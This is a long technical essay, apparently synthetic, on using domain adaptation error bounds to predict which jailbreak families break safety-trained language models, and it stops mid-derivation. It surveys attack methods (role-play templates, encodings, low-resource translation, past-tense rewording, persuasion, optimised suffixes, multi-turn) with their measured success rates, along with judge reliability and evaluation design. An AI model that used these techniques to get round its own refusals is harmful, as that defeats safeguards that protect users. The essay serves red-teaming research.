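# Domain adaptation bounds as predictors of which jailbreaks will break a safety-trained model

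## Safety training, jailbreaks and learning under distribution shift

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them further to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud, and the result is called a safety-trained model. A jailbreak is a harmful request reworded or wrapped in other text to try to make such a model comply. Domain adaptation is an older branch of machine learning theory that studies classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. Its best-known results are upper bounds on how often a classifier will err on the new data, computed in part from how much the new data differ from the old. If refusing is a form of classification and a jailbreak is a form of new data, such a bound might predict which jailbreaks will break a model before anyone tries them.

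Testers usually find out which jailbreaks will break a model by red-teaming, which means running attacks on the model and judging its responses. This is getting expensive for the best-defended models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every frontier model they tried, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models, and that testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A prediction that needed only samples of prompts would cost much less, though testers might only be able to use it to decide where to look first.

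### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and it picks up what that text contains, including harmful knowledge. A much smaller training stage then shapes how the model behaves. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the common method, in which people rank or score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the developer trains the model towards the answers those people prefer.

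*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's procedure in more detail. OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples. It attaches the written safety policy to a prompt, records a model's reasoning and answer, and discards the examples that a judge model finds unsafe. It then trains on the original prompt without the policy, so the model has to learn to recall the policy unaided. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a reward score pushes the model towards better answers. For OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, which amounts to a yes-or-no decision about the prompt, the kind of decision that domain adaptation theory was made for.

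GPT-5 is harder to treat as a binary classifier that either answers or refuses. Yuan and colleagues replaced the refusal reward with a product, *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* measures helpfulness from 0 to 1 and *s* runs from 0 for a severe policy violation to 1 for none. A severe violation receives no reward however helpful it is, while a general answer that omits the dangerous detail can receive more than a flat refusal. The model may therefore answer fully, give a safe outline, or refuse and redirect the user. One can still reduce these to two outcomes by labelling each response harmful or harmless, but the label then depends on the response as well as the prompt.

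A model's source distribution is the set of prompts used to train its refusals, which often includes more than plain harmful requests. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) wrapped harmful instructions in several ways (role-play, added prefixes and suffixes, long lists of innocent requests) and kept the cases in which the model refused the plain version but answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. After such training, some attacks are part of the source distribution, and outsiders seldom know which attacks a commercial developer has trained on.

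### Jailbreaks and their families

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack on a prompt *P* that asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt *P*′ and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to *P*. They count a refusal as a failure and use a third label, "unclear", mainly for responses that wander off topic or show the model did not understand *P*′. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which changing a prompt's surface form but not its intent moves the model's output away from refusal.

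An attack family is a group of jailbreaks built by the same method. Six come up again and again:

- Role-play and templates. The attacker slots the request into a fixed text, which typically casts the model as a character or the exchange as fiction.
- Encodings. The request arrives in a cipher, a computer text code or a distorted spelling that the model can still read.
- Translation, often into a language with little text online.
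- Persuasion, where the attacker argues that helping would be reasonable or gives a respectable-sounding purpose.
- Optimised suffixes. A search algorithm tries out changes to a string of tokens and keeps those that make compliance likelier. The string may mean nothing to a human reader.
- Multi-turn attacks, which spread the request over several messages and usually open with harmless ones.

The boundaries between attack families are loose. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. Nineteen use ciphers, the other nine rely on techniques such as role-play and suffixes, and some combine several methods. Some attackers also revise their prompts based on the model's last response. The target distribution, meaning the prompts that one attack family produces, then depends on the model under attack, and sampling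 it requires attacking a model.

### Two explanations of why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, and researchers still classify attacks by these reasons, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

The first is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covered, and when using them it follows instructions without having learned to refuse. Encoded requests are a clear example. On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with 3% as written and with 34% when Wei and colleagues put them in a common text encoding. GPT-4 was vulnerable because it could read the encoding. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not, so it complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its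 responses were "unclear".

That result is a problem for any theory in which prompts farther from the training data are always more dangerous. A prompt can lie so far from that data that the model fails to understand it, and the attack fails too. Wrapping a request in a jailbreak can also backfire for less obvious reasons. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), unsafe responses to requests for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67% when testers applied jailbreaks, though they rose in every other category of harm.

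The second explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and stay harmless, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker might add innocent-looking rules about the form of the answer that a refusal would have to break. To check that the rules themselves caused the model to comply, Wei and colleagues also tested inverted rules. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests when the rules excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when the rules were inverted. The researchers attribute the problem to the training objective, which typically includes a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model. Safety therefore trades off against pretrained behavior from the start, and a larger dataset would not remove this trade-off.

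### The spam filter

The standard illustration of domain adaptation is a spam filter. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes a filter trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user. The new user's mail has a different mix of senders, subjects and vocabulary, but people broadly agree on what counts as spam, so the filter should still be of some use. An earlier paper by the same group, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, gives the guiding intuition that the closer the two distributions are, the better the filter should do. The parts of this example can be mapped onto refusal.

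| | Spam filter | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Source distribution | Mail of the existing users | Prompts used to train refusal |
| Target distribution | Mail of the new user | Prompts from one attack family |
| Decision | Spam or not | Refuse or comply |
| Costly error | Spam gets through | The model complies with a harmful request |
| What stays fixed | Agreement on what is spam | A harmful request is harmful in any wrapping |

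The last row is the most important. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) state the condition formally in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*. The distribution of inputs, P(*X*), differs between source and target, while P(*Y* | *X*), the rule that assigns labels *Y* to inputs *X*, is the same in both.

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a classifier's error on data it has not yet been tested on. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a classifier's error on the target distribution is at most its error on the source distribution, plus a term for the divergence between the two, plus the joint error of the best single classifier for both, with an allowance for finite samples. The bound holds with high probability for all classifiers in a chosen class simultaneously. Estimating the divergence takes only unlabelled examples, so nobody has to label the new user's mail. A spam filter may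 do far better than its bound, and a filter with a higher bound may make fewer mistakes than one with a lower bound. If the new user wants newsletters that everyone else reports as spam, no single filter suits both the new user and the others, so the joint error is large, but unlabelled mail will not reveal this.

### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

Mismatched generalization is almost the same as this set-up, since the inputs lie outside the safety data, the model can still read them, and the right answer has not changed. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, tested the idea by varying the structure of prompts while keeping their meaning fixed. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. They also tried to move prompts back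 towards the source distribution by rewriting each input in plain English and checking whether the model refused that version before GPT-4o answered. Against two strong families of image-based attack, this reduced the attack success rate (the share of attack prompts that a judge counts as successful) from 44% to 6%. A distribution-shift account would predict this drop, but the rewriting also gives the model a second chance to refuse, which may explain some of it.

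Domain adaptation bounds fit jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives less well. Peláez-González and colleagues describe a model's training as overlapping regions of language. Mismatched generalization occurs in regions the preference data miss, while competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful responses overlap, which the data do cover. A prompt in that overlap may succeed even if it is close to the source distribution, because training pushed the model both to help and to refuse, and a divergence between distributions does not measure that conflict. Broomfield and colleagues exclude these attacks from their framework because the attacks can greatly change the input's meaning, which weakens the assumption that its label stays the same. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for harmful regions with too few training examples, where small perturbations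 can make the model comply. Optimised suffixes probably belong in this category.

The division between competing objectives and mismatched generalization is not clean. Wei and colleagues classify role-play attacks under competing objectives, yet they cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. The most popular of those templates succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4. Training data that covers an attack evidently helps a model resist it even when the objectives conflict.

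Defining "far" is a harder problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that putting harmful requests into the past tense raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, allowing 20 attempts per request. To a human reader, this is a much smaller change than translation into another language, yet earlier studies had found that refusal training carries over between languages fairly well. Broomfield and colleagues' results for GPT-4o roughly agree, with success rates of 10% in English, 24% in Welsh and 8% in Tamil. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that a model represents the same request almost identically in two languages but differently in two tenses. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense refusals. Once these made up 5% of the training mix, the attack stopped working, although the model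 also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. The gap therefore behaves like missing training data, but a distance computed from the wording alone would probably have missed it.

### Two senses of "transfer", and the question

Jailbreak researchers use "transfer" in two senses. The first, which is the subject here, is whether refusal learned on the training prompts carries over to attacks the same model has not seen. The second is whether an attack built against one model works on another. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that suffixes optimised on Vicuna, an open model, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% of requests to GPT-4o. A bound on one model's error does not explain that drop. Domain adaptation has also been used to improve jailbreak detectors. *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses it to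 adapt a detector from general-purpose data to robotics, so the shift it addresses is in the setting.

The question is whether domain adaptation bounds rank attack families in the order of their success against a safety-trained model. The test uses one model, its source distribution and several attack families. For each family, a bound on the model's error is computed from samples of prompts, without any record of which attacks worked. The attacks are then run, and the ranking by bound is compared with the ranking by measured success rate, which depends on the judge and the number of attempts.

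Predictions are judged one model at a time because the order of attack families by success rate can change from model to model. *RedDarwin* (2026) found that role-play was the strongest category against two models and cross-lingual attacks were the strongest against a third. Sometimes the order hardly changes. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), adaptive tree search (an automated search over many variants of a prompt) came first against all three models tested, followed by iterative refinement, persuasion and static templates, even though persuasion succeeded 7.63% of the time against one model and 0.42% against another. The results for one of those models would have been enough to rank the families for the other two, and a bound ought to predict the order better than a ranking copied from another model.

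In the 2023 results, the role-play template succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3, while the text code succeeded on 34% and 38% respectively. The two attacks rank in opposite orders on the two models. A divergence computed only from the prompts' wording, against one public collection of harmful prompts, is the same for both models, so it cannot predict both orders. The calculation has to include something specific to the model, either its actual safety-training data or its internal representation of the prompts.

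## Posing the prediction: prompts, labels and outcomes

To extend the bound from spam to jailbreaks, we have to treat refusal as a classification problem. The input *x* is a prompt. The classifier *h* is the safety-trained model, and *h*(*x*) is "refuse" or "comply", depending on how the model responds. The correct label *y* is "refuse" when the request inside the prompt is harmful and "comply" when it is not. The error on an attack family is the probability that *h*(*x*) differs from *y* on a prompt drawn from that family. If every request in the family is harmful, the error is the probability that the model complies.

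A classifier in the theory gives one answer per input, but a language model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Fixing the random seed turns the model into an ordinary classifier, and averaging over seeds gives its expected error. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the model complies with prompt *x* in a single response. The error on a family of harmful requests is then the average of *q*(*x*) over the family's prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) estimated this quantity by sampling 20 responses per prompt, discarding incoherent ones, and taking the share of the rest in which the model did not refuse.

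### The source sample

The calculation requires a sample of the prompts on which the model learned to refuse, and outsiders can get one only if the developer publishes its safety data. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, with safety prompts from three public sets: 10,983 from CoCoNot, 50,000 from WildJailbreak and 50,000 from WildGuardMix. Together they make up about 12% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. A later stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, reuses many of these safety prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses filtered versions of the same three sets, so nearly the same source sample is available for a newer model.

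These sets contain more than plain harmful requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which has four parts: harmful requests, benign requests, and a jailbreak-wrapped version of each. The wrapped harmful prompts combine two to seven tactics found in real users' jailbreaks, so a model trained on them has already seen many attacks. CoCoNot includes requests that a model should turn down for reasons other than harm, such as an incomplete question. "Refuse" means something different for those prompts, so they are best left out of the source sample.

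Even when a model's safety data is published, it may not be the only source of the model's refusals. When the Tülu 3 team left the safety sets out of fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, which suggests that the model learned some refusals elsewhere. Ordinary chat data can be one source. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that the general training mix for the earlier Tülu 2 included refusals, some of them followed by compliance in the same response. Later training also affects how often a model refuses. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* refused 17.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful test prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 71.7% in its final 3.1 version.

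For a closed model, the source sample has to be a guess. A public dataset may be a poor substitute, because *WildTeaming at Scale* found a clear gap in attack success rates between models trained on public data and models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4, which were trained on private data.

Attack prompts may also appear in the training data, and a family can then look both close to the source and easy to refuse merely because of this overlap. Chang and colleagues removed such prompts with a test from *Tulu 3*. The test drops an evaluation prompt if more than half of its tokens fall within eight-token sequences that also occur in a single training prompt.

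Even someone who knows the source sample exactly cannot be sure which attacks will work. Chang and colleagues took 75 small base models, three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes, and gave each the same safety training twice with different random seeds. They compared the 150 models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Non-refusal rates correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in safety-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed.

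A ranking computed only from prompt text could not fit both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and it cannot identify the best template for each of these 150 models either. It might still get much of the order right, since 0.811 is a high correlation. Which template ranks first is also partly luck, because each template had only about 13 prompts on average. But the safety data alone are evidently not specific enough to the model, and the bound probably needs the model's internal representation of the prompts as well.

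### The target sample

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the requests behind an attack as draws from a stated distribution of things an attacker might want. A fixed template or text code changes a request in the same way whatever model is under attack, so anyone can build a target sample by applying it to a list of requests. Using the same list for every attack family keeps differences in topic out of the comparison. It also allows a paired test, in which the tester sends each request with and without the template or code. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* calls the resulting difference the Resilience Gap and warns that choices outside the attacks can still influence the outcome.

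In an adaptive attack such as PAIR, an attacker model rewrites the prompt after each response, so running the attack on the target model to collect sample prompts reveals part of the outcome that the bound is meant to predict. A tester can use a substitute model instead, but the resulting prompts may differ from those the attack would produce against the target. Adaptation may also make the bound invalid.

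Each wrapped prompt inherits its label from the base request, which assumes that a harmful request stays harmful in any wrapping. The label can be wrong if the wrapping removes the harm. Building WildJailbreak required filtering out rewritten prompts that had drifted off topic or become low-risk. The label can also be wrong if the base request was never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a large evaluation had classed as prohibited political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were acceptable. Answering the two acceptable requests still raises a model's measured error.

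### Why harmful requests are not enough

In a target sample of only harmful requests, the correct label is always "refuse", so a model that refuses everything has zero error on every attack family. If the source sample also contains only harmful requests, that model has zero error there too, so the bound's joint error term (the lowest combined error any single classifier could achieve on both distributions) is zero.

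Real models can come close to this. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general data plus different parts of WildJailbreak. With only the harmful parts, the attack success rate on held-out WildJailbreak attacks fell to 0.2%, but the model also refused 54.4% of benign requests in similar wrappings. With all four parts, the two rates were 1.7% and 1.6%. The harm-only model does better on harmful requests alone, but if both kinds count equally, its error is about 27%, compared with under 2% for the other model. In the *Olmo 3* evaluations, a model called K2-V2 was more extreme, refusing 99.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful test prompts and answering only 5.7% of the benign ones. Its average error is 47%, close to the 50% it would get by refusing everything.

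The remedy is to add benign requests in the same wrappings, so that a classifier has to use the request rather than the wrapping. This is easy for templates and encodings, which can be applied to any text. Harmful and benign requests need separate error counts, however. WildJailbreak's test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 benign ones, so a model that refused everything would have a pooled error of only 11%.

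Adding benign requests also changes what the bound limits. Let π be the share of harmful requests in the sample, *a* the rate of wrongful compliance and *r* the rate of wrongful refusal. The total error is

error = π*a* + (1 − π)*r*,

and since *r* cannot be negative, *a* is at most error/π. With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, a bound of 0.2 on the total error guarantees only that wrongful compliance is at most 0.4. A family might also get a high total error because its wrapping makes the model refuse harmless requests. Red-teamers care mainly about *a*, so that is the rate to compare with the bound, with *r* reported beside it.

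### Non-refusal and harmful help

So far "comply" has meant "not refuse", but a response can avoid refusing without helping anyone. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the success criteria in seven jailbreak studies. One criterion was only the absence of refusal wording, while others were whether the response addressed the request, was harmful or broke a company's safety policy. Huang and colleagues then ran attacks on GPT-4o mini, threw out responses with refusal phrases and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. Only 73, or 22%, gave a complete and relevant answer to the original question.

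Non-refusal fits the theory better, because harmful help also depends on whether the model understands the prompt and knows the answer. Every harmful answer is a non-refusal, so an upper limit on non-refusal is also an upper limit on harmful help. The two outcomes can still rank families differently, because non-refusals are much more likely to be useful in some families than in others. For GPT-5, whose safe outlines are neither refusals nor errors, harmful help is the only sensible outcome to measure.

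The method of judging success can have a very large effect on how attacks rank. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with the same 50 harmful requests and judged the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier assigned each response a risk score. The third judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, gave refusals a score of zero and rated other responses from 1 to 5 for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) they were. Those responses scored (*s* + *c* − 2)/8 overall, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The rates below are averages over the three attacked models.

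| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by an attacker model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
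| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation into low-resource languages ranked first under keyword matching and last under the model judge. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 selected responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The rank correlation between the two methods is about −0.46, so a bound that matched the keyword ranking perfectly would do worse than chance against the model judge.

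Keyword matching does not even measure non-refusal reliably. Persuasion succeeded on 92% of requests to Vicuna under keyword matching but on 100% under the model judge, presumably because some responses included a refusal phrase and then helped. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their model judge against independent human labels, so its results cannot be treated as ground truth either.

### Errors in the judge

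Studies disagree about how far automatic judges can be trusted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found many close to chance on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27-B's. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested the same classifier on 400 other responses and found it 88.3% accurate.

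Differences between the samples probably explain much of this gap. In the first study, another judge had already marked every response as harmful, so the obvious refusals were missing, while Mu's 400 responses included refusals. Mu also tested six judges on Huang and colleagues' 330 non-refusals. The most accurate, at 95.2%, was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, compared with 78% for calling every response a failure. About a third of the successes that judge reported were false.

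A judge's errors would matter less if they affected every family equally. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a single response per request. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes, then

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The same arithmetic applies to two attack families. Researchers can also use it to correct the measured rates, by labeling some responses from each family by hand, estimating TPR and FPR, and solving for α. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a simpler correction moved Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a prompt, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

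### Attempts and configurations

Most published success rates count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. If attempts on a prompt are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*(*x*), the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*(*x*))^*K*, and the success rate is the average of this over prompts. Domain adaptation bounds limit the average of *q*(*x*), which can rank families differently. Suppose that in one family the model complies 40% of the time with half of the prompts and never with the rest, and that in another it complies 10% of the time with every prompt. The first family has the higher success rate with one attempt (20% against 10%), but the second has the higher rate with 20 attempts (88% against 50%).

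Nguyen and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind on Vicuna. When rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and nested fiction had a single response, rewriting beat nested fiction by 64% to 32%. When each attack had at most five responses, nested fiction beat rewriting by 66% to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

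Repeating a request can work even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B each of their 50 requests 100 times in its original wording. The model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses per plain request from a similar model, with the randomness of its output set high, and measured a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier evaluation of that model had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Some apparent differences between families may therefore come from differences in the number of tries. False positives also accumulate with more tries. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes has a 63% chance of making at least one such error across 100 harmless responses.

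A bound on *q* for one response also gives a bound for *K* responses, because 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K* is never more than *Kq*. But the bound grows in proportion to *K*, so a 5% limit on one response reaches 100% at 20 attempts and rules nothing out. Measured success rates can be extrapolated further. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) treats the number of variations of a prompt and the number of responses to each variation as separate budgets. Biroli fitted a five-parameter model to results from up to 100 variations and used it to predict success rates at 10,000. The predictions held under two judges, but most of the experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, and the approach does not cover attacks that learn from earlier responses.

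An attack's success rate can also vary widely with its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 configurations of an attack that teaches the model a cipher. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of 100 requests and the average was 16%, but for every request, at least one configuration succeeded. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best configuration succeeded on 17% of requests, the average was 2.7%, and 43% of requests were broken by at least one configuration. PAIR varied less. On Mistral-7B, the best of its nine configurations succeeded on 69% of requests, the average was 39.7%, and together the nine broke at least 88%.

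A target sample that mixes all 36 ciphers equally leads to a bound on the average rate across ciphers. That bound does not limit the rate for an attacker who knows the best cipher, let alone one who tries them all. Either the family should be a single configuration, or the prediction should state the weight given to each configuration.

### A well-posed prediction

For the comparison between bounds and attacks to mean anything, the tester has to settle the following before running any attacks:

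1. The exact version of the model, and the training stages whose prompts make up the source sample, with any overlapping attack prompts removed.
2. One list of harmful requests and one of benign requests. A person checks the labels, and every family wraps the same two lists.
3. The configurations in each family and their weights. For an adaptive attack, this includes the model on which the tester collected the prompts.
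4. The main outcome, which is the rate of wrongful compliance in a single response, averaged over prompts. The rate of wrongful refusal goes beside it.
5. A written definition of compliance, a judge that applies it, and enough hand-labelled responses from each family to correct the judge's errors.
6. Any larger number of attempts, as a separate outcome. The number is the same for every family and for the unwrapped requests.
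7. The rank correlation that would count as success, with a margin of error for each rate. With 50 requests and one response to each, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the order of two families with similar rates may be noise.

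## Choosing a bound and reading its terms

Most domain adaptation bounds have the same three parts as the spam filter's: source error, divergence and joint error. They differ mainly in how they measure divergence. The choice of measure matters a great deal for ranking attacks, because divergence is usually the only part that varies between attack families and that a tester can compute.

### The problem with total variation distance

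An obvious measure is total variation distance. Ben-David and colleagues define it as

d₁ = 2 × the largest value of |P_S(*B*) − P_T(*B*)| over all sets of inputs *B*,

where P_S and P_T are the probabilities of a set under the source and the target. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 2, when no prompt could come from both. Their first theorem limits a classifier's target error to its source error, plus d₁, plus a term for how often the correct labels differ between the two distributions.

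They then give two reasons for replacing d₁. One is that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. If a tester draws two samples of 1,000 prompts from the same distribution, hardly any prompt will appear in both. Let *B* be the set of prompts in one sample. *B* contains all of that sample and almost none of the other, so the estimated distance is about 2 when the true distance is 0.

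The other reason is that d₁ is too strict, since it considers sets of inputs that have nothing to do with the mistakes a classifier could make. If an attack family puts every request into a fixed template that never occurs in the safety data, the set of prompts containing that template has probability 0 under the source and 1 under the target, so d₁ is 2. The same is true of every other unseen template and text encoding, so total variation distance would give the same score to a template that never works and one that nearly always does.

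Ben-David and colleagues address this by choosing a hypothesis class *H* (a set of classifiers) and considering only the sets of inputs on which two classifiers in *H* disagree. Each pair of classifiers has one disagreement rate on the source and another on the target, and the HΔH-divergence is twice the largest gap between these rates over all pairs. An unseen template raises the divergence only if some pair disagrees at a different rate on prompts with the template than on the training prompts.

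The HΔH-divergence is never larger than d₁, and it can be estimated from samples if *H* has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in *H* can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "refuse if the score is above a cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of cut-off results in refusing the lower-scoring of two prompts and complying with the other. Linear classifiers on 1,600 features have a VC dimension of 1,601.

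### The theorem and its proof

Let ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) be the errors of a classifier *h* on the source and the target, and let ε_S(*h*, *g*) and ε_T(*h*, *g*) be the rates at which *h* and *g* disagree on each. Let *D* be the true HΔH-divergence and *D̂* its value on samples of *m*′ unlabelled prompts from each distribution. Let *d* be the VC dimension of *H*, and let *b* be the classifier in *H* with the lowest combined error on the source and the target. The joint error is then λ = ε_S(*b*) + ε_T(*b*).

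Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues states that, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, every *h* in *H* satisfies

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*D̂* + 4√[(2*d* log(2*m*′) + log(2/δ)) / *m*′] + λ.

The proof uses a triangle inequality for disagreement. If two classifiers disagree about a prompt, any third classifier must disagree with at least one of them. So the disagreement rate of *f* and *g* is at most that of *f* and *k* plus that of *k* and *g*. The inequality still holds if the correct labels replace any one of the three classifiers.

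1. ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_T(*b*) + ε_T(*h*, *b*). This is the triangle inequality on the target: wherever *h* is wrong, either *b* is wrong too or *h* and *b* disagree.
2. ε_T(*h*, *b*) ≤ ε_S(*h*, *b*) + |ε_T(*h*, *b*) − ε_S(*h*, *b*)|. The target disagreement is at most the source disagreement plus the gap between them.
3. |ε_T(*h*, *b*) − ε_S(*h*, *b*)| ≤ ½*D*. By definition, ½*D* is the largest such gap over all pairs in *H*, and *h* and *b* are one of the pairs.
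4. ε_S(*h*, *b*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ε_S(*b*). This is the triangle inequality again, on the source.
5. Putting these together gives ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*D* + ε_S(*b*) + ε_T(*b*), and the last two terms add up to λ.
6. With probability at least 1 − δ, *D* exceeds *D̂* by no more than the square-root term in the theorem, including its factor of 4. Here Ben-David and colleagues use 2*d* as a limit on the VC dimension of the disagreement sets.

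The bound contains only half of *D*, so step 6 would justify a factor of 2 instead of the 4. The printed theorem is valid but looser than necessary. Step 3 loosens the bound far more, because it replaces the gap for one particular pair with the largest gap for any pair in the class. Several later bounds were designed to reduce this looseness.

### What the terms mean for a model that refuses

The source error is the share of ordinary training-style prompts on which the model makes the wrong decision, either helping with something harmful or refusing something harmless. A tester can estimate it on labelled prompts held out from training, without running any attacks. The theorem uses the true source error, so the measured rate needs an added margin for sampling error.

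The divergence *D* is large if two refusal policies in *H* make the same decision on nearly every training prompt but different decisions on many of an attack family's prompts. In that case, the training prompts don't determine how to treat that family, though the model itself may still refuse all of its prompts. *D* is also large if two policies disagree often on the training prompts and rarely on the attack prompts, which is no reason for alarm. Defining *D̂* requires only samples of unlabelled prompts, but finding the worst pair of policies is hard, so testers have to approximate it.

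The square-root term depends only on the VC dimension, the number of prompts and the chosen δ, so the content of the prompts doesn't affect it. The tester knows all three values in advance.

λ measures whether any one policy in *H* could treat both the training prompts and the attack prompts correctly. It is high if the wrapping makes harmful and harmless requests look alike to every classifier in the class. Unlabelled prompts do not reveal it. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would have no need to adapt a source classifier. They ignore it in their own experiments on product reviews, where they judge it negligible. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, repeats that λ generally cannot be estimated without labels from the target, and that in the worst case no bound can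 do without it.

In their earlier paper, Ben-David and colleagues argue that λ can be assumed small because correct labels usually follow a similarly simple rule in both domains. They admit that one can construct a labelling that some classifier in *H* fits well on the source while every classifier in *H* fits it badly on the target, but they doubt that this happens in realistic problems. That view is reasonable for newspapers and medical abstracts, but less safe when an attacker designs the target distribution to make a classifier fail.

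### Choosing the class

The theorem covers only classifiers in *H*, so it applies to a safety-trained model only if *H* contains the model. When it does, the theorem also works in reverse. Ignoring sampling error,

½*D* ≥ ε_T(*h*) − ε_S(*h*) − λ.

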